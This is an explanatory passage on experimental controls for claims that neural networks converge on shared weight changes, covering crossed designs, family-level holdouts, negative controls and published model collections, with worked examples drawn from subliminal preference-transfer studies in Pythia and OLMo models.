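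### Stating the claim and choosing what to vary

*The MultiBERTs* distinguishes an artefact (one trained model) from the procedure that produced it. Many published results about BERT came from the single model that Google released, so they might be true of BERT's training procedure or only of that model. Convergence claims are usually broader still, covering several procedures.

A testable claim might be that fine-tuning any competent base model of a given architecture on arithmetic changes its weights mostly within the same ten directions in each layer. A competent base model of that architecture whose fine-tunes learn arithmetic outside those directions would refute the claim.

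The list of shared ingredients should include less prominent details, such as the prompt template and the version of the training software. Researchers need to vary only the ingredients that could plausibly produce the similarity. The table lists the usual candidates.

| Ingredient varied | What the researcher can rule out if the similarity persists | What could still explain the similarity |
|---|---|---|
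| Seed | One shared set of random starting weights | Everything else in the recipe |
| Data order | The sequence in which examples arrived | The examples themselves, the starting weights |
| Dataset | Those particular examples | A common source or format |
| Objective | One formula for scoring errors | The data, the base model |
| Optimiser | One rule for updating the weights | Gradient descent in general |
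| Base model | Weights inherited from one ancestor | The architecture, similar pretraining text |
| Architecture | One network design | The data, the objective |

Some of these controls change more than their names suggest. A new seed usually changes both the starting weights and the data order. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection of Pythia language models, it also changes the training sequences, because the software shuffles documents before cutting the text into pieces of equal length. If the similarity persists despite these changes, one experiment has ruled out several causes. If it disappears, the researcher has to vary the ingredients separately to find out which one mattered.

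### A worked crossed design

In a crossed design, researchers train a network for every combination of the chosen ingredients. For example, two separately pretrained base models with the same architecture, two fine-tuning datasets, two objectives and three seeds give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 fine-tuned networks, or 276 pairs.

A pair's similarity is the cosine between the two networks' weight changes from their base models. The base models' neurons are in different orders, so the researcher first reorders one base model to match the other and applies the same reordering to all its fine-tunes. Choosing the order before looking at the fine-tunes keeps the search for a matching order from inflating the measured similarity.

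The table shows two invented outcomes, one typical of recipe clustering and the other of a common solution. It leaves out pairs with other combinations of shared ingredients.

| What the two networks share | Pairs | Mean similarity (recipe clustering) | Mean similarity (common solution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four ingredients | 24 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Only the seed | 12 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Only the objective | 24 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
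| Only the dataset | 24 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Only the base model | 24 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Everything except the base model | 12 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Everything except the seed | 24 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

If the researcher had used only one base model, the two outcomes would have been hard to tell apart. Mean similarities would have ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 under recipe clustering and from 0.68 to 0.81 under a common solution. The difference appears only in pairs with different base models.

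We can split the similarity among the ingredients by treating each network's change as a sum of perpendicular parts. One part is common to all 24 networks, one comes from each ingredient, and the rest is unique to the network. If we scale every change to length 1, the squared lengths of its parts add up to 1, and the expected cosine of two networks is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts they share. In the recipe-clustering outcome, sharing only the base model raises the similarity from 0.02 to 0.62, so the base model's part has a squared length of 0.60. The same subtraction gives the squared lengths for the other ingredients.

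| Part of the weight change | Recipe clustering | Common solution |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all 24 networks | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Dataset | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Objective | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Seed | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Unique to the network | 0.15 | 0.15 |

As in PCA, the variance leaves out what all the networks share, which is shown in the top row. The base model explains 61% of the variance (0.60/0.98) under recipe clustering and 16% (0.06/0.38) under a common solution. Those percentages are worth reporting, but the 0.62 in the top row bears most directly on the claim.

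This split assumes that the parts add up, which the researcher can check. Under recipe clustering, two networks that share everything except the base model should have a similarity of 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.25, as they do in the table. If the measured value were 0.45, some ingredients would be interacting. For example, a dataset might push the weights in a distinctive direction only when it is combined with a particular objective.

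Even the common-solution outcome would be fairly weak evidence for a general claim. All 24 networks have the same architecture and optimiser, either of which could account for the 0.62. They also come from only two base models, which may have been trained on much the same text. If the researcher can run only 24 fine-tunes, eight base models with three fine-tunes each would give 28 pairs of base models to compare, which is more useful here than extra seeds.

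### Keeping recipe families together

Researchers often test a pattern by leaving out one network, finding the pattern in the others, and checking whether it fits the one they left out. This test is much too easy if the others include close relatives of the omitted network. Falk and colleagues built a collection of ten base models with 24 fine-tunes of each. The fine-tunes that learned their task reasonably well ended, on average, only about an eighth as far from their own base model as the base models were from one another. Anyone who leaves out a single fine-tune still has 23 others from the same base model to learn from.

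The better test leaves out a whole recipe family, here a base model and all its fine-tunes. The researcher finds the shared directions in the other nine families, measures how much of the tenth family's variation they explain, and repeats this for each family. The baseline is the variation explained by the same number of random directions.

*Model Zoos* (Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how much shared starting weights can matter. The researchers trained two versions of their collections of small image networks over a grid of hyperparameters. One version reused seeds 1 to 10 for every combination, so networks with the same seed and the same initialisation rule began from the same weights. The other drew new seeds each time. A linear classifier was then used to predict, from a network's weights, which of four initialisation rules the network had started from. For networks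 that read handwritten digits, the classifier was right 94.3% of the time with reused seeds and 42.6% with new ones.

No network was used in both training and testing, but with reused seeds, the classifier could be tested on networks that had the same starting weights as those it was trained on. The inflation was worse for predicting a network's accuracy. With reused seeds, the weights appeared to explain 66.5% of the variation in accuracy, but with new seeds, the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Summary statistics for each layer predicted both properties about as well with new seeds as with reused ones, so they contained information that did not depend on recognising particular starting weights.

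Reusing seeds barely changed the average similarity over all pairs, with a mean cosine distance of 0.977 for reused seeds and 0.988 for new ones. The difference was small because only about one pair in forty had both the same seed and the same initialisation rule, which is a good reason to group pairs by what they share, as in the crossed design.

Testing on networks from outside the family is still not routine. *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods for learning from weights mostly trained on networks for a single image dataset. It also sets up tests on networks from outside the training collection.

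Significance tests should keep families together too. Seven of the ten base models in Falk and colleagues' collection learned from labels and three learned without them. To test whether this difference affects the fine-tunes, a researcher can shuffle the two descriptions among the base models and give each fine-tune the description assigned to its base model. There are only 120 ways to choose which three learned without labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. Shuffling the descriptions among all 240 fine-tunes could give a far smaller p-value, but it would wrongly treat the 24 fine-tunes of each base model as independent.

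### Networks that should not show the effect

A negative control is a case where the supposed cause is absent. For a claim about what networks learn, the simplest negative control is a set of untrained networks with the same architecture and initialisation rule. The researcher runs the whole analysis on them, including any search for the best alignment, and any similarity it finds did not come from learning.

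Networks early in training are also a useful comparison. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often Pythia models with different seeds gave the same answers to multiple-choice science questions, using a score where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The score peaked at about 0.7 around training step 1,000, when the models were only beginning to do better than guessing, then settled near 0.5 as they improved. They suspect that the early models all favoured the same wrong answers. Since agreement peaked while accuracy was still low, agreement by itself is poor evidence that the networks had found the right solution.

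Another negative control uses real inputs with shuffled training labels, so that a picture of a frog may carry the label "lorry". The network can only memorise these labels, so anything it shares with normally trained networks comes from the inputs, the architecture or the optimiser, not from the relation between pictures and labels. Guth and Ménard used this control, but the comparison is cleaner if both groups of networks train for equally long. For fine-tuned language models, the equivalent control shuffles the answers among the questions. If fine-tuning still changes the weights in the same direction, that direction probably reflects the format of the data.

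A negative control works best when it differs from the real case in only one respect. In some of their subliminal learning experiments, Tang and colleagues trained a teacher model to like bears, using about 8,000 documents that mention in passing how popular bears are. They trained a "placebo" teacher on a similar number of documents that matched in type, voice and length but contained no animals or preferences. Students of the placebo teacher show how much the process alone changes a student.

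### Removing and swapping the common part

Even if 500 networks from many families still share a ten-dimensional subspace after these controls, the subspace could be irrelevant to the task. To test this, the researcher can delete the part of each network's weight change that lies in the subspace and measure how much accuracy falls. Deleting an equally large part in random directions shows how much damage to expect from any change of that size. Syed's translated misalignment directions failed this comparison.

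Swapping is a more demanding test, which replaces one network's coordinates in the subspace with those of a donor network from another family. If the subspace holds a common solution, the altered network should still work when the donor learned the same task, and should lose its old skill or even acquire the donor's when the donor learned a different one.

Another control keeps only the suspected part and discards the rest. Tang and colleagues suspected that a teacher passes on its favourite animal partly through how often it writes each number. They counted the first numbers in the teacher's sequences and built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. The new sequences kept 40 to 92% of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in four OLMo models. Experiments on Pythia alone would have made the frequencies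 look like the main explanation.

None of these tests shows where the common part came from. Fine-tunes of the same base model inherit its weights, and deleting those weights would ruin every fine-tune. Functional tests therefore have to be combined with changes to the training recipe.

### Varying starting weights and data order in Pythia

Tang and colleagues used a crossed design to study subliminal learning, although they measured how well one model's preference passes to another, not how similar the models' weights are. They varied whether the teacher and student models had the same starting weights and whether they had seen their pretraining data in the same order. For OLMo, they varied the pretraining dataset instead of the order. The table gives the share of students that ended with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain among those students in percentage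 points.

| Teacher and student | Pythia: share above all controls | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: share above all controls | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different data order or dataset | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same data order or dataset | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

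All of these conditions produced more successful students than expected by chance. The percentages are only a rough guide to which condition works best, because the number of control students to beat and the mix of animals varied between conditions. For a fairer comparison, Tang and colleagues matched students by training settings. In the tests of a preference for dogs in Pythia, pairs that shared starting weights but not data order gained an average of 6.8 points more than pairs that shared neither. Sharing only the data order made no detectable difference.

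Teachers and students built from the same model gained another 37.9 points. Most of this advantage seems to come from having the same finished weights, which sharing starting weights and data order did not guarantee. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original starting weights, data order and software version, but on 8 processors instead of 32. Splitting the work differently changes how sums are rounded, and those tiny errors can accumulate. Preferences passed between the original and the retrained copy only about as well as between models with the same starting weights but different data orders.

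Shared starting weights also had no detectable benefit in OLMo, where the three conditions with different models were statistically indistinguishable. This may be because the OLMo models with the same starting weights had trained on different datasets rather than on one dataset in different orders.

The OLMo experiments also show why the number of families matters more than the number of networks. Same-model pairs gained 8.3 points more than pairs with different starting weights and the same dataset, with 1,050 students in each condition. But those students came from only three teacher–student combinations per condition, and Tang and colleagues tested the difference by shuffling labels among whole combinations. The smallest possible two-sided p-value was therefore 0.10, which is the value they obtained.

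### When the control was not clean

The three published "weight-seed" models should have been a clean control for starting weights, but something reset them to Pythia-160M's weights at the first step. The only difference Tang and colleagues identified at that point was in the optimiser, Adam, which keeps running averages of past training signals. Those averages already included a signal computed from the intended starting weights before the reset. Yet by the end of training, the three models were about as far from Pythia-160M as models trained on a different data order, so the mistake was not obvious from their finished weights.

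They checked the data orders using the models' input weights, which have one row for each token. The data change a row only after its token has appeared. Most tokens appear in the first batch, so the few rows still unchanged at an early step form a fingerprint of the order. The "data-seed" models had Pythia-160M's starting weights and a different data order, so they were a valid control. However, their orders did not match those of the fully reseeded models, even though the published description said they should.

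Tang and colleagues trained some of the replacements with a newer version of the same software, using the same nominal settings. The old version lowers the learning rate to its minimum by about step 115,000 and holds it there, while the new one keeps lowering it until training ends at step 143,000. With the new version, the learning rate summed over all steps was about 6% higher, and a copy of Pythia-160M trained that way was much less able to pass on preferences. The software version should therefore count as part of the training recipe, even when every setting in the configuration file is the same.

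### Collections that make these controls affordable

Few researchers can pretrain dozens of networks to test one claim, so published collections of networks are valuable. Many other public models differ in data, optimiser and design all at once, as *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) points out, so they are hard to use for such tests.

| Collection | Networks | What varies | Main limitation as a control |
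|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | Seed | Starting weights and data order change together |
| PolyPythias | 50, with ten seeds at each of five sizes | Seed, size | One dataset, at most 410 million weights |
| DataDecide | 1,050, from 25 datasets, 14 sizes and three seeds | Dataset, size, seed | Below the largest size, two of the three seeds stop after 25% of training |
| Model Zoos | 50,360 in 27 collections | Dataset, seed, initialisation, optimiser and other settings | Image networks with at most about 11 million weights |
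| Vision transformer zoo (Falk and colleagues) | 10 pretrained, 240 fine-tuned | Pretraining objective and seed, fine-tuning settings | One dataset for pretraining and one for fine-tuning |

Three seeds, a common choice, may be too few. Two of the ten Pythia models with 410 million weights had sudden jumps in their training loss and ended up noticeably worse than the rest. A study that picked three of the ten at random would have a 47% chance of missing both.

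Training a network for every combination of ingredients quickly becomes impossible. The image networks that Eilertsen and colleagues trained could differ in dataset, optimiser, initialisation, activation function and seven other choices, which makes 466,560 combinations before counting the learning rate. They drew recipes at random and trained 13,000 networks, covering less than 3% of the combinations. Because they drew each ingredient independently, the effect of one can still be estimated while the others vary, though rare interactions are easy to miss.

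Paired comparisons make better use of a collection of base models. If a researcher fine-tunes each of the 25 MultiBERTs models with two objectives and compares the results within each model, differences between the base models largely cancel. *The MultiBERTs* also provides a program for measuring the remaining uncertainty. It draws 25 models at random from the 25, allowing repeats, resamples the test questions in the same way, recalculates the result, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results reflects the uncertainty from having a limited number of models and questions.

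### What these controls cannot reach

The most obvious limit is the amount of computing required. Each MultiBERTs model took about 1,728 hours on Google's specialised chips, or 43,200 hours for all 25, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights for this reason. They mention a set of ten Llama-2 models, each with 7 billion weights and a different seed, but its makers had not released it.

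Results from small models may carry over to large ones. In the PolyPythias, measures of how linguistic information develops during training followed nearly the same course at all five model sizes, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. But all five sizes are much smaller than today's largest models, and unstable runs appeared only at the largest of them.

Varying the architecture is easier, but weights can't be compared directly across architectures. Tang and colleagues could still test whether a preference transfers between Pythia and OLMo, because a preference is a behaviour and can be measured in both models. Other comparisons have to use predictions, internal representations or summary statistics such as the stable rank, and agreement in any of these is a weaker result than agreement in weights.

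Almost all available networks share some parts of their training recipe. Among DataDecide's 25 datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline are all filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and many of the others are variants or mixtures of such datasets. A similarity that held across all 25 could still come from the way people write on the web.

Gradient descent is harder still to replace, since no other method trains large networks nearly as well. The skull-drawing network from Picbreeder is one of the few made without it, having evolved under human guidance. But this network and its conventionally trained counterpart are only one pair of toy networks, and they differed in more than the search method, so they can't show how much of the similarity among ordinary networks is due to gradient descent.
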